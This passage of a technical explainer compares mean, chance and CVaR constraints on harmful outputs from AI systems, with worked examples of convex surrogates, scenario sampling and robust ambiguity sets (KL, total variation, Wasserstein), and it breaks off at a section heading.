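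Conversely, *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) points out that any chance constraint is a mean constraint on an indicator cost, which is 1 when the original cost exceeds τ and 0 otherwise.

Holland (2024), in *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control*, proves a related result for training objectives. When each prediction is scored only as right or wrong, a classifier with the lowest possible error rate is also optimal by VaR, by CVaR and by several criteria from distributionally robust optimization, so switching to one of those criteria cannot improve on it. Similarly, the choice between a mean, a chance and a CVaR constraint matters only when harm varies in severity.

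Cost can still vary by degree, however, if the developer changes the unit, for example by assigning each prompt a cost equal to its elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled response is harmful. Consider two models that each give harmful responses 1% of the time. The first has a 1% risk on every prompt, while the second always responds harmfully to 1% of prompts and never to the rest. Their mean cost is the same, but CVaR at 5% is 1% for the first model and 20% for the second.

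Zhai and colleagues take advantage of this effect. In their example, a single classifier with 90% accuracy has a CVaR of 1 at α = 10%, because the worst tenth of cases are all errors. They then consider five classifiers that average 90% accuracy, with at least four of them right on every case. Picking one of the five at random for each case keeps the accuracy at 90% but lowers CVaR to 0.2, because the same number of errors is spread over more cases. This is valuable if the worst cases belong to one neglected group, but a developer who cares about the total number of harmful responses gains nothing.

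### Does coherence matter for AI harms?

CVaR is well regarded in finance partly because it has a property called coherence. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed four requirements for a risk measure. An activity that never loses more than another must not have a higher risk. Adding a fixed loss to every outcome must raise the risk by that amount, and doubling every loss must double the risk. Finally, the risk of two activities together must not exceed the sum of their separate risks, which is called subadditivity. The survey *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) notes that CVaR is coherent but VaR is not, because it violates subadditivity.

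Policy A can illustrate the violation. A company could use one system for all its work, with a 4% chance of a failure that costs 100, or divide the work between two systems that fail independently, each with a 4% chance of a failure that costs 50. The mean cost is 4 either way. With two systems, the chance of at least one failure rises to 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, but the chance of losing 100 falls to 0.16% because both systems must fail.

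| Arrangement | Share of cases above τ | VaR at 5% | CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system | 4% | 0 | 80 |
| Two independent systems | 7.84% | 50 | 51.6 |

The company would pass the chance constraint with one system and fail it with two, so the constraint favours using one system, while CVaR favours using two. In a talk also called *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Heath, one of the four who proposed the requirements, complained that VaR can discourage diversification and does not allow a firm to allocate risk limits among its activities. With CVaR, a firm can give two products a limit of 0.5 each and know that the CVaR of their combined cost is at most 1. With chance constraints, it must also divide α between the products. If each product costs more than 0.5 in at most 2.5% of cases, their combined cost exceeds 1 in at most 5%, but these limits can be much stricter than necessary.

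*How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2017) argues that coherence makes sense outside finance, and interprets subadditivity as one robot making up for another's failure. The argument is convincing for machines that break down independently, but less so for two copies of the same language model, which have the same weaknesses. If both copies fail in the same 4% of cases, the loss is 100 each time and CVaR is again 80, so dividing the work has not reduced it.

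The requirement about doubling costs raises a more serious difficulty. Unlike money, a learned cost score has no natural unit, so a response with a score of 2 may not be twice as harmful as one with a score of 1. Suppose a policy's responses score 1.2 in 4% of cases and 0 otherwise. Its CVaR at 5% is 0.96, so it passes at τ = 1. Squaring every score would leave the ranking of the responses and the threshold unchanged, but CVaR would rise to 1.15 and the policy would fail. The violation rate would stay at 4%, because a chance constraint requires only that the cost model put each response on the correct side of the threshold. A mean or CVaR constraint also depends on how large the scores are. For text, this probably matters more than diversification.

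### Absolute failures and graded harms

A chance constraint suits a harm with a natural threshold beyond which the size of the excess hardly matters. Tangri and Calliess mention margin calls, in which a broker demands more money from an investor whose losses have passed a set level, and actions that destroy a robot's components. If a robot arm breaks at any load above 1, a load of 2 is no worse than a load of 1.1. Policy C is then acceptable, and a CVaR constraint would reduce reward to prevent larger overloads that do no additional damage.

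Chance constraints also have an advantage when the developer knows little about the most extreme costs. Sarykalin and colleagues explain that VaR ignores the tail of the distribution, which is often poorly estimated, and that estimates of VaR are statistically more stable than estimates of CVaR. Suppose a developer scores 1,000 responses and computes CVaR at 5% from the worst 50. If the cost model wrongly scores one of those 50 at 10,000 instead of 10, CVaR rises by about 200, while the share of responses above a threshold of 1 does not change. But this insensitivity is dangerous when the extreme score is correct. Sarykalin and colleagues give the example of traders who sell unprotected options and face a very small chance of enormous losses, which VaR may not reflect.

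CVaR is the better choice when violations differ greatly in severity and the scores reflect the difference. A developer would not want to treat the leak of one email address as equal to the leak of a hospital's patient records. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, objects to chance constraints in general because the tolerated rate does not distinguish inconvenience from disaster. How much weight to give the tail also depends on the use. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that a medical system may need almost zero tolerance for harmful outputs, while a more permissive trade-off can be acceptable for a general assistant.

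If the scores are reliable enough to separate minor harms from major ones but not to be averaged, a developer could instead use two chance constraints. For example, the developer could allow the cost to exceed 1 in at most 5% of cases and 10 in at most 0.1%. Policy C would pass both, B would fail the first and A would fail the second by a wide margin. However, the second limit is harder to test because it concerns much rarer events.

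Rockafellar calls it "generally ridiculous" to rely on averages for constraints, and asks who would be satisfied with a building that is safe only on average. Rockafellar does consider averages suitable for long-run operation in which ups and downs can safely cancel out. An AI company might reasonably limit its average computing cost, or the average cost of small errors for which it compensates customers. The mean multiplied by the number of cases is the expected total, so a mean constraint is the natural choice when the total is what matters and no single case can do irreparable damage.

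| Constraint | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mean: E[C] ≤ τ | How much harm is there per case, averaged over all cases? | Whether a few cases account for most of the harm |
| Chance: Prob(C > τ) ≤ α | How often does harm exceed the threshold? | How far it exceeds the threshold |
| CVaR: CVaR(α) ≤ τ | How harmful are the worst cases on average? | How harmful the very worst case is |

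## Making a chance constraint solvable

A training algorithm needs a direction in which to move the policy's weights, and a count of violations often doesn't provide one. Suppose the threshold τ is 1 and a response in the training data has a cost of 1.3. The count stays the same whether that cost falls to 1.1 or rises to 50. The count is a step function that changes only when a cost crosses the threshold, so its slope is zero almost everywhere.

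The set of acceptable decisions can also have a shape that makes an algorithm stop before it finds the best one. In an example from Küçükyavuz and Jiang, a planner wants to minimize the total of two quantities, x₁ and x₂. Two requirements must hold together at least 60% of the time: 2x₁ − x₂ must be at least ω₁, and x₁ + 2x₂ must be at least ω₂, where the random pair (ω₁, ω₂) has nine possible values. The decision (0.55, 0.35) meets both requirements 66% of the time and (0.5, 0.5) meets them 70% of the time, but the point halfway between them does so only 46% of the time. The acceptable set is therefore not convex. An algorithm that reaches (0.5, 0.5) will stop there, because every small move either increases the total or violates the constraint. It will miss (0.55, 0.35), which has a total of 0.9 instead of 1.

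Even checking whether a single decision satisfies a chance constraint can be hard. Nemirovski and Shapiro cite Khachiyan's result that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can precisely compute the probability that a weighted sum of independent random numbers, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, stays below a limit. In practice, the probability can be estimated by sampling. About 10,000 draws give an estimate to within one percentage point, however many random quantities there are, but each further decimal place takes about a hundred times as many draws.

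Finding the best decision is harder still. Geng and Xie (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, review proofs that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can solve every chance-constrained problem or even guarantee a result within a fixed factor of the best one. These proofs cover the hardest cases, so a method may still do well on a particular problem.

### The easy cases

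The simplest exception is a single requirement in which the random quantity appears in a term by itself, such as holding enough stock to meet uncertain demand. With α = 5%, the planner stocks enough to meet the 95th percentile of demand.

Another exception is a cost that is a weighted sum of normally distributed quantities, with weights x that the planner chooses. The cost is then normally distributed too, and the chance constraint is equivalent to

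E[C] + Φ⁻¹(1 − α) · √(xᵀΣx) ≤ τ

Σ is the covariance matrix of the random quantities, so the square root is the standard deviation of the cost. Φ⁻¹(1 − α) is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability α, which is 1.645 at 5% and 3.09 at 0.1%. If the mean cost is 10, the standard deviation is 6 and the threshold is 25, the left side is 19.9 at α = 5%, which meets the constraint, and 28.5 at α = 0.1%, which violates it. For α up to one half, the acceptable set is convex and standard solvers solve the problem quickly.

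Prékopa's log-concave distributions also often give a convex set, but the probability can still be hard to compute, as it is for Khachiyan's uniform distribution, which is log-concave. Nemirovski and Shapiro call the combination of a convex set and a computable probability a "rare commodity". A chance constraint on a neural network is unlikely to have both, because the network's output is not linear in its weights.

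### A convex curve above the step

When no exact method is available, a planner can look for a conservative approximation, which is an easier constraint that implies the original one. Nemirovski and Shapiro construct a family of these using the excess cost, C − τ. The violation probability is the average of a step function that is 1 when the excess is positive and 0 otherwise. They replace this step function with a convex, nonnegative, nondecreasing function φ with φ(0) = 1. Since φ is at least 1 where the step function is 1 and at least 0 everywhere else, it never lies below the step function.

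Dividing the excess by a positive scale s does not change its sign, so for every s > 0,

Prob(C > τ) ≤ E[φ((C − τ)/s)]

If the right side is at most α, the chance constraint holds. How close the bound is depends on s. A very small s makes the curve steep, so that even a slight excess counts for a great deal. A very large s flattens the curve towards 1 everywhere, and a bound of 1 on a probability is useless. Earlier work by Pintér had fixed the scale in advance, whereas Nemirovski and Shapiro let the solver choose it. To do so they multiply both sides by s and require that

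s · E[φ((C − τ)/s)] ≤ s · α for some s > 0

If the cost is convex in the decision, the difference between the two sides is convex in the decision and s together, so a convex solver can find the best values of both at once.

Stanford University's lecture notes work out three choices of φ, each named after a classical inequality.

| Version | φ(u) | Constraint, for some s > 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Markov | max(1 + u, 0) | E[max(C − τ + s, 0)] ≤ s · α |
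| Chebyshev | max(1 + u, 0)² | E[max(C − τ + s, 0)²] ≤ s² · α |
| Chernoff | eᵘ | E[exp((C − τ)/s)] ≤ α |

To see how they differ, suppose a policy has a cost of 2 in 1% of cases and 0 in the rest, and the threshold is 1. The excess is then 1 in the bad cases and −1 in the others. In the Markov version with s = 1, a bad case counts as 2 and a harmless one as 0, so the bound is 2%, and no other scale gives a lower one. The best Chebyshev bound is 4.0%, and the best Chernoff bound is 19.9%. With α = 5%, the policy passes the first two tests but fails the third, even though its true violation rate is only 1%.

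The Markov bound was the smallest because no other φ in the family can give a better one. A convex curve lies on or above any of its tangents, so a φ with φ(0) = 1 and slope a at zero is at least 1 + a·u. It is also never negative, so it is at least max(1 + a·u, 0). If a is zero, the curve is at least 1 everywhere and the bound is useless. If a is positive, the solver can absorb it into the scale, which turns max(1 + a·u, 0) into the Markov version.

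The Markov version is also the CVaR constraint in another form. Dividing it by α and writing t for τ − s gives

t + E[max(C − t, 0)] / α ≤ τ for some t

CVaR is the minimum of the left side over the trial cut-off t. Choosing the best scale is therefore the same as choosing the best cut-off, and the constraint becomes CVaR(α) ≤ τ. This makes CVaR the least conservative convex substitute for a chance constraint within this family.

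The looser versions have other uses. Without the maximum, the Chebyshev version depends only on the mean and the standard deviation of the cost, and it simplifies to

E[C] + √((1 − α)/α) · (standard deviation of C) ≤ τ

This has the same form as the constraint for normal distributions, but at α = 5% the multiplier is 4.36 instead of 1.645. The policy with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 6 now scores 36.2 and fails by a wide margin. The multiplier is larger because the guarantee must hold for any distribution with that mean and standard deviation.

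The Chernoff version is useful when the cost is a sum of many independent random terms. The exponential of a sum is a product, so a solver can treat each term separately, while the CVaR of the same sum may be difficult to compute without simulation. Nemirovski and Shapiro built their main method, the Bernstein approximation, on this property. The method requires no sampling, so it remains practical when α is tiny. However, the harm done by a trained policy seldom splits into independent terms with known distributions, and the exponential is very sensitive to outliers. With s = 1, a single score 10 above the threshold counts for about 22,000 violations. For some heavy-tailed distributions, the average of the exponential is infinite at every scale, so Nemirovski and Shapiro had to replace such distributions with bounded, rounded ones in their experiment.

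If several limits must hold together, the planner can apply any of these versions to the largest excess across the limits, or divide α among the limits and constrain each separately. Letting the solver choose the division would make the problem nonconvex, so the simplest option is to divide α equally.

### How much caution the approximation adds

The Stanford notes include a test with five decision variables and ten random constraints that all had to hold at once with 90% probability. The test used 1,000 sampled cases to solve the problem and 10,000 others to check the result.

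| Method | Objective (higher is better) | Cases in which all ten constraints held |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR (Markov) | 3.60 | 96% |
| Chebyshev | 3.43 | 96% |
| Average values in place of random ones | 7.98 | 3% |

Ignoring the randomness was clearly unacceptable. But both approximations violated the constraints in only 4% of cases when the limit was 10%, so they probably gave up some of the objective for more safety than was required. The size of this loss is unknown, because 3.60 is only a lower bound on the best value possible when the constraints must hold in 90% of cases.

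Nemirovski and Shapiro did estimate the loss in one example. An investor divides one dollar between cash and 64 risky assets, and wants the highest profit that the portfolio will reach with 95% probability. An investor who required certainty would keep everything in cash and earn nothing. The Bernstein approximation gave a portfolio with a target profit of 5.86%. In 10,000 simulations, the portfolio fell short of that target only 0.2% of the time, although the investor would have accepted 5%. Nemirovski and Shapiro then raised α in the approximation until the simulated risk was just within the 5% limit. Setting α to 30% gave a target profit of 6.89% and a simulated risk of 4.3%. They also calculated that no portfolio could reach more than 7.99% with 95% probability, so raising α closed about half of the gap between 5.86% and that bound.

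A developer who trains with a CVaR constraint but cares only about the violation rate could do the same by loosening α in the surrogate and measuring the true rate on separate data. *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (2026) takes a related approach in control engineering, adjusting the weight on CVaR and then certifying a candidate on independent data. A candidate that fails the CVaR condition may still pass this certification. If the developer tests many candidates on the same data, one may pass by luck, so each test has to be stricter than if there were only one. Tuning makes no sense if the developer chose CVaR to limit severe harm, because a looser α would weaken that protection.

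### Solving the problem on a sample

Another approach keeps the step function and leaves the counting to the solver. Sample average approximation replaces the true distribution with N sampled cases and gives each case i a variable zᵢ that must be 0 or 1:

Cᵢ ≤ τ + M · zᵢ for every case i, and z₁ + … + z_N ≤ α · N

If zᵢ is 0, the cost of case i must be within the threshold. If zᵢ is 1, case i is one of the permitted violations, and M is large enough that the threshold no longer restricts its cost. If each cost is linear in the decision, the problem is a mixed-integer linear program. Given enough time, commercial solvers can find the best decision for the sample and prove that it is optimal.

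A solver may need a lot of time. It typically starts with an easier problem, in which each zᵢ can be a fraction, and then branches into the cases zᵢ = 0 and zᵢ = 1. Suppose N and M are both 1,000 and α is 5%, so 50 violations are permitted. A cost that exceeds the threshold by 10 needs a zᵢ of only 0.01, so all 1,000 cases could exceed it by that much and count as only 10 violations. The easier problem is then a poor approximation of the real one, and the solver has to explore a great many branches.

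Küçükyavuz and Jiang review ways to tighten the formulation. For example, if a supplier may fail to meet at most 50 of 1,000 sampled demands, the supply must at least equal the 51st-largest demand. For each of the 50 larger demands, the solver can then replace M with the difference between that demand and the 51st. Such improvements have made much larger problems solvable, but they depend on costs with a simple structure.

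A decision that violates the constraint in exactly 5% of the sample could easily violate it in more than 5% of new cases. The planner can allow for this by imposing a stricter rate α′ on the sample. One sample-size formula from Geng and Xie grows in proportion to the number of decision variables and to 1/(α − α′)². The formula applies to every decision that meets the stricter limit with a small margin, even if the solver has not found the best one.

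The scenario approach avoids counting altogether by requiring the decision to satisfy the constraint in every sampled case. It needs no integer variables, so a convex problem remains convex. The sample has to be large enough that a decision with no violations in it will, with probability at least 1 − δ, violate the constraint in at most a share α of new cases. The formula that Nemirovski and Shapiro quote for n decision variables is

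N ≥ (2n/α) · ln(12/α) + (2/α) · ln(2/δ) + 2n

With α and δ both at 1%, this gives the 285,063 cases mentioned earlier for 200 variables, and about 1.4 trillion for a billion weights.

Later work reduced these numbers considerably. Campi and Garatti's *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs* gives the example of the narrowest strip that contains 1,650 random points in a plane. The strip is described by three numbers, and only three of the points determine it. Removing any of the other 1,647 would not change it, so those points behave much like test data that the strip has passed. Whatever the distribution of the points, the strip covers at least 99% of it with a confidence of about 99.999%. An earlier bound gave a negative number for this confidence, so it guaranteed nothing in this example.

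Convexity matters here because it guarantees that at most n cases hold the solution in place. Campi and Garatti prove that the probability of exceeding the violation rate α is then at most

the sum over i from 0 to n − 1 of (N choose i) · αⁱ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ⁱ

This is the chance of seeing fewer than n violations in N independent cases when each is a violation with probability α. For 200 variables, the bound reduces the required sample to about 23,400 cases, a twelfth of the earlier figure, but a billion variables still require about 100 billion cases. The bound is exact for some problems, so no tighter one can hold for all convex problems.

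The scenario approach can also be very cautious, since each additional case can only restrict the decision further. In the portfolio example, the formula required 14,684 cases, which gave a portfolio with a measured risk of 0.1% and a promised profit of 5.57%. With 550 cases, the risk was 4.0%, still within the limit, and the promised profit rose to 6.74%. But a planner who uses so few cases has no advance guarantee that the solution meets the risk limit and has to check it by simulation.

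### What carries over to neural networks

The inequality behind the surrogates doesn't require convexity, and it holds for any weights, however training arrived at them. If the average of φ((C − τ)/s) over a set of cases is at most α, then at most a share α of those cases are violations. A mediocre policy can therefore still meet the constraint on those cases.

However, if one run fails to bring CVaR below the threshold, a different run might still succeed, because the problem is not convex. The lack of convexity also weakens the case for a convex surrogate. Some language-model training uses a ramp that levels off at 1, which is closer to the step function than a convex surrogate is.

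The CVaR surrogate also has to work with the small random batches of data that developers usually update a network's weights with. It uses only cases above the cut-off, and at α = 1%, about half of all batches of 64 cases contain none of the worst 1%. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) instead generates a new sample of losses from the current policy at every iteration and computes CVaR from all of it. Where possible, the method fits a standard curve to the extreme losses, so that the estimate does not depend only on the few largest. Drawing a new sample each time also accounts for changes in the distribution of losses as the policy changes, but each update takes more computation.

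Another option is to train directly on the indicator cost that Tangri and Calliess describe, without a surrogate. The mean of this cost is the violation probability. Although each outcome is either a violation or not, the probability usually changes smoothly with the weights if the policy samples its actions from a probability distribution. A small change in the weights makes a harmful action slightly more or less likely, so the algorithm has a gradient to follow.

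*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) trained a policy in this way on a problem small enough for the true values to be calculated. The permitted violation rate was 13%, and training aimed for 12.3% to leave a margin for error. The selected policy had a true rate of 12.6%, and an independent check on about 600,000 trajectories (complete runs of the policy) correctly accepted it. Its return was 4.30, compared with 4.17 before training and 4.51 for the best policy found by numerical search, so training achieved less than half of the possible improvement after 168 million trajectories. The violation estimate was accurate, but this is a lot of data for a small problem, and collecting that much would be far harder if each trajectory were a long conversation with a large model.

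Exact mixed-integer methods do not extend to training neural networks, because they rely on costs that are linear, or nearly linear, in the decision. The cost of a network's output depends on its weights through many nonlinear layers. Training on a sample still makes sense, but no practical solver can prove that the resulting policy is the best one for that sample.

The sample-size formulas of the scenario approach also fail, since their derivation depends on convexity, as Kuhn and colleagues stress. Gallo, Zoggia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* that in a non-convex problem, the number of cases that hold the solution in place has no general limit below N itself. Nobody can then say in advance how many cases will be enough. The formula for sample average approximation requires only a limit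 on how quickly the cost can change with the decision, but at α = 1% and α′ = 0.5%, it would require tens of trillions of cases or more for a billion weights.

Gallo and colleagues study problems in which the decision and the random quantity enter the constraint separately, such as scheduling power plants to meet an uncertain demand. The highest sampled demand for each hour then determines which schedules are acceptable, regardless of the number of plants or the complexity of the schedule. The guarantee therefore depends on the number of separate demands rather than the number of decision variables, and it holds even for a suboptimal schedule. A policy's weights and prompts rarely separate like this, because the cost depends on how the network processes each prompt.

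Garatti and Campi (2024), in *Non-convex scenario optimization*, show that after solving a non-convex problem, a planner can still bound the solution's violation rate. The planner finds the smallest set of sampled cases that would have led to the same solution and derives the bound from the size of that set. A smaller set gives a stronger bound. For a neural network, finding the set could mean removing cases one at a time and retraining after each removal.

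*Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) offers a more practical procedure that works with any training algorithm. It trains the policy on a small part of the data, adds the remaining case that the policy handles worst, and trains again, repeating until the policy satisfies the constraint on all the remaining cases. The size of the final training set then determines the bound. The method makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It also holds back no data for testing, which is useful when data are scarce. A developer who can easily generate thousands of new test prompts gains less from it, because testing on fresh cases avoids the repeated training.

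Both methods assume that past and future cases are independent draws from a single distribution, so their bounds may no longer hold once users change what they ask.

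## Choosing the ambiguity set and its size

How strict a robust constraint is depends on which distributions its ambiguity set contains and how far they can lie from the nominal one. Even a very large set can exclude the distribution shift that occurs.

For a language model, the ambiguity set naturally goes around the distribution of prompts, since the distribution of responses changes during training. The same kinds of set can also go around a simulator's transition probabilities, as in robust Markov decision processes, or around the human judgments in preference training.

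### Known mean and variance

A moment ambiguity set contains every distribution that matches certain averages, most often a mean and a variance. The constraint must then satisfy the rule that came up earlier as the Chebyshev approximation:

E[C] + √((1 − α)/α) · (standard deviation of C) ≤ τ

To derive it, let μ be the mean and σ the standard deviation, and suppose the threshold lies k standard deviations above the mean, so that τ = μ + kσ. Take any positive number u. Whenever the cost reaches τ, the square (C − μ + u)² is at least (kσ + u)². The average of that square is σ² + u², so Markov's inequality gives

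Prob(C ≥ τ) ≤ (σ² + u²) / (kσ + u)²

The right side is smallest at u = σ/k, where it equals 1/(1 + k²). This is at most α when k is at least √((1 − α)/α), which gives the rule.

The bound is no stricter than necessary, because one distribution reaches it. Under that distribution, the cost is μ + kσ with probability α and μ − σ/k otherwise. For a mean of 10, a standard deviation of 6 and α = 5%, the cost is 36.2 in 5% of cases and 8.6 in the rest. The worst 5% of cases all have the same cost, so VaR and CVaR are equal. This is why replacing the chance constraint with CVaR is no more conservative for this kind of ambiguity set. *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2018) cites this result, which is due to Zymler and colleagues.

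The extra margin needed to allow for a distribution of any shape grows quickly as α falls. The table gives the required number of standard deviations between the mean and the threshold.

| α | Normal distribution | Any distribution with the same mean and variance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.645 | 4.36 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 9.95 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 31.6 |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00 | 31,623 |

With a mean cost of 10 and a threshold of 25, the robust rule allows a standard deviation of up to 3.4 at α = 5%, but only 0.47 at α = 0.1%. A policy can meet the 0.47 limit only if its cost hardly varies, and the easiest way to achieve that may be to refuse most requests.

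A mean-variance set covers any change in the distribution's shape that keeps its mean and variance fixed, but not changes in the mean or variance themselves. Kuhn and colleagues describe larger sets that let both vary within limits, and the developer can choose those limits so that the set contains the true distribution with a given level of confidence. If the mean could be as high as 11 and the standard deviation as high as 7, the left side of the rule would rise from 36.2 to 41.5.

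Rare harms make the mean and standard deviation hard to estimate. Suppose a policy has a cost of 1,000 in 0.2% of cases and 0 otherwise, and α is 0.1%. A developer who tests 500 cases has a 37% chance of seeing no harm. Both estimates are then zero, and the rule accepts a policy that violates the constraint at twice the tolerated rate.

More data would fix that problem, but it would not make the set smaller. As Chen and colleagues point out, a moment set contains every distribution with the right moments, even after the developer has seen a million cases and knows the distribution's shape quite well. Some researchers exclude implausible shapes, for example by allowing only distributions with a single peak. That seems a poor choice for AI harms, since a policy that is nearly always harmless and occasionally terrible has two peaks.

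### Reweighting the observed cases

Divergence sets keep the shape of the nominal distribution in view. They contain the distributions that result from making some cases more likely and others less likely, within a limit. The most common measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a distribution P from the nominal distribution P̂:

KL(P, P̂) = the sum over all cases z of P(z) · ln( P(z) / P̂(z) )

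The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same, and the ambiguity set contains every P whose divergence is at most r.

Let p be the violation rate under the nominal distribution. The most economical way to raise it to q is to multiply the probability of every violating case by q/p and shrink all the others by a common factor. The worst rate in the set is therefore the largest q for which

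q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ r

At a radius of r = 0.01, a nominal rate of 5% can rise to 8.4%, and a rate of 0.1% can rise to about 0.8%. The same formula applies to the share of any group of cases. If medical questions make up 2% of prompts, their share can rise to 4.3% at this radius.

Kuhn and colleagues cite a proof by Hu and Hong that a chance constraint over a KL set is equivalent to an ordinary chance constraint with a stricter tolerated rate. A developer can therefore handle this kind of robustness by changing one number and keeping the training method. For r = 0.01, the formula gives these rates:

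| Tolerated rate for every distribution in the set | Equivalent rate under the nominal distribution |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 0.16% |
| 0.1% | 1.7 in 100 million |

A radius r that halves a tolerated violation rate of 5% divides a tolerated rate of 0.1% by about 60,000, which leaves about 1.7 violations per 100 million cases. Confirming a rate that low would take about 180 million test cases without a violation. A developer who picks r without working out the equivalent rate could easily impose a requirement that no useful policy can meet.

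The same set gives no protection against a failure that never occurs in the data. If 1,000 test prompts produce no violation, the worst violation rate in the set is zero however large r is, because multiplying a probability of zero by any factor leaves it at zero. Chen and colleagues regard this as a serious drawback when data are few or each case has many dimensions, because the data are then unlikely to include every case that matters. One remedy, from Jiang and Guan, is to smooth the nominal distribution so that it gives some probability to cases near the observed ones.

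Another remedy is to swap the two distributions in the divergence. The condition KL(P̂, P) ≤ r defines a likelihood set, in which P may give probability to unseen cases. If the data contain no violations, the worst rate in this set is 1 − e^(−r), or 1.0% at r = 0.01. When there are finitely many possible cases and N independent observations, the set contains the distributions that make the data at least e^(−rN) times as probable as the nominal distribution does. For N = 300 and r = 0.01, this factor is about 5%, so the worst rate of 1% is the ordinary 95% confidence bound for 300 tests without a violation.

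Total variation distance is simpler still. It is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give the same event, so a policy with nominal violation rate p has a worst-case rate of p + r within distance r. Kuhn and colleagues connect it with a model from robust statistics in which a share r of the data comes from an arbitrary source. That model suits a concern about attackers, who might account for 1% of traffic and send anything. But if r equals the allowed rate α, only a policy with no nominal violations can pass, and if r exceeds α, no policy can.

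| Set with r = 0.01 | Worst rate if 0.1% of cases are violations | Worst rate if none are |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.8% | 0% |
| Likelihood | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Total variation | 1.1% | 1% |

The radii have different meanings, so the rows do not show which set is stricter in general. The last column matters more, because a developer who has trained away every known failure learns nothing from the KL set but can still learn something from the other two.

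A limit on the mean cost under a total variation set requires a known maximum cost, because the worst-case mean is unbounded if no maximum is known. For a radius r, the worst distribution moves a share r of probability from the lowest-cost cases to that maximum. In the earlier example of 100 episodes with a mean of 10, a radius of 1% raises the worst-case mean to 20 if the maximum is 1,000.

### CVaR as a limit on reweighting

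Instead of limiting an overall divergence, a developer can cap the factor by which any single case becomes more likely. Take N equally likely cases and let no case's probability grow to more than 1/α times its original value, so that its new weight is at most 1/(αN). The mean cost is highest when the most costly cases get the maximum weight. The weights add up to 1 after αN cases, and every other case gets zero. The result is the plain average of the worst share α, so

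CVaR(α) = the highest mean cost over all reweightings that multiply no case's probability by more than 1/α

CVaR at 5% is thus the worst mean over all reweightings that raise no case's weight more than 20-fold. A limit on CVaR, the cautious substitute for a chance constraint, also limits the mean under every distribution in an ambiguity set, which links CVaR and chance constraints to DRO. More generally, Kuhn and colleagues explain that, under a technical condition, every coherent risk measure is the worst mean over some set of distributions.

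This gives a second way to choose the α in a CVaR constraint. If the developer expects the mix of prompts to change, but no kind of prompt to become more than four times as common, CVaR at 25% is enough to keep the mean cost within the limit. CVaR at 5% is enough even if a group that now sends 5% of the prompts comes to send all of them.

The mean stays within the limit, but the violation rate may not. The earlier policy, with a cost of 1.2 in 4% of cases, passes at a threshold of 1 because its CVaR at 5% is 0.96. If the harmful cases become 20 times as common, the mean is still only 0.96, but 80% of cases exceed the threshold. To keep the violation rate at or below 5% after such a change, the developer would need a nominal rate of at most 0.25%. Like the KL set, the ambiguity set for CVaR excludes anything that the data do not contain.

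### Moving the observed cases

A Wasserstein set covers new cases that resemble old ones. Kuhn and colleagues compare two distributions to two piles of sand. The work of moving sand is its amount multiplied by the distance it travels, and the Wasserstein distance is the least total work needed to turn one pile into the other. The radius r limits this total. With r = 0.01, the set includes distributions in which every case has moved by 0.01, 1% of cases have moved by 1, or 0.1% have moved by 10.

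For a chance constraint, the worst distribution spends the budget on the cases that are closest to becoming violations. In a robot test, for example, a case's distance to the unsafe set could be how far an obstacle would have to shift before the robot hit it. Let d₁, d₂ and so on be these distances for N sampled cases, from smallest to largest, with zero for a case that is already unsafe. Chen and colleagues prove that, for any positive r, the chance constraint holds for every distribution in the set exactly when

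(d₁ + d₂ + … + d_αN) / N ≥ r

If αN is not a whole number, the sum includes the matching fraction of the next distance.

The proof adds up how much of the budget each move uses. Each sample carries a probability of 1/N, so making sample i unsafe takes dᵢ/N from the budget. The least that can make a share α of the samples unsafe is the amount needed to move the nearest αN of them, which is the left side of the formula. If the budget is no larger than that, no distribution in the set has a violation rate above α. If it is larger, the remainder is enough to move part of the next sample's probability, and the rate exceeds α.

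Suppose there are 100 samples, α is 5%, and the five smallest distances to the unsafe set are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Their sum divided by 100 is 0.01, the largest radius at which the policy passes. At r = 0.008, the budget covers the first four samples and half the weight of the fifth, so the worst-case violation rate is 4.5%. If the other 95 samples are all 0.5 away from the unsafe set, the worst-case rate at r = 0.02 is 7%. The nominal rate is only 1%, but whether the policy passes at a given radius depends on how close the safe samples are to the unsafe set.

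The theorem does not extend to r = 0. If ten of the 100 samples are unsafe, the five smallest distances are all zero, so the inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0 and holds even though the policy's violation rate is twice the limit. With any positive radius, the same policy does not satisfy the inequality.

For problems with linear requirements, Chen and colleagues turn the robust condition into a mixed-integer program. It has the same number of binary variables as the non-robust version and adds one continuous variable per sample and one further continuous variable, so robustness adds little to the size of a problem that is already hard.

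A limit on the mean has a similar guarantee. If the cost changes by at most L per unit of distance, moving the cases can raise the mean by at most L · r. Kuhn and colleagues report that this bound is exact for many linear prediction models. For a neural network, L may be very large, which makes the bound too loose to use.

The Wasserstein set excludes large jumps that affect many cases at once. If a new group of users comes to send 5% of all prompts, and those prompts are at a distance of 2 from anything in the data, the Wasserstein distance of the change is 0.1, ten times the radius r in the example. A developer could raise r to include this change, but the set would then also include distributions in which every existing case shifts slightly.

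### How CVaR shrinks the permitted radius

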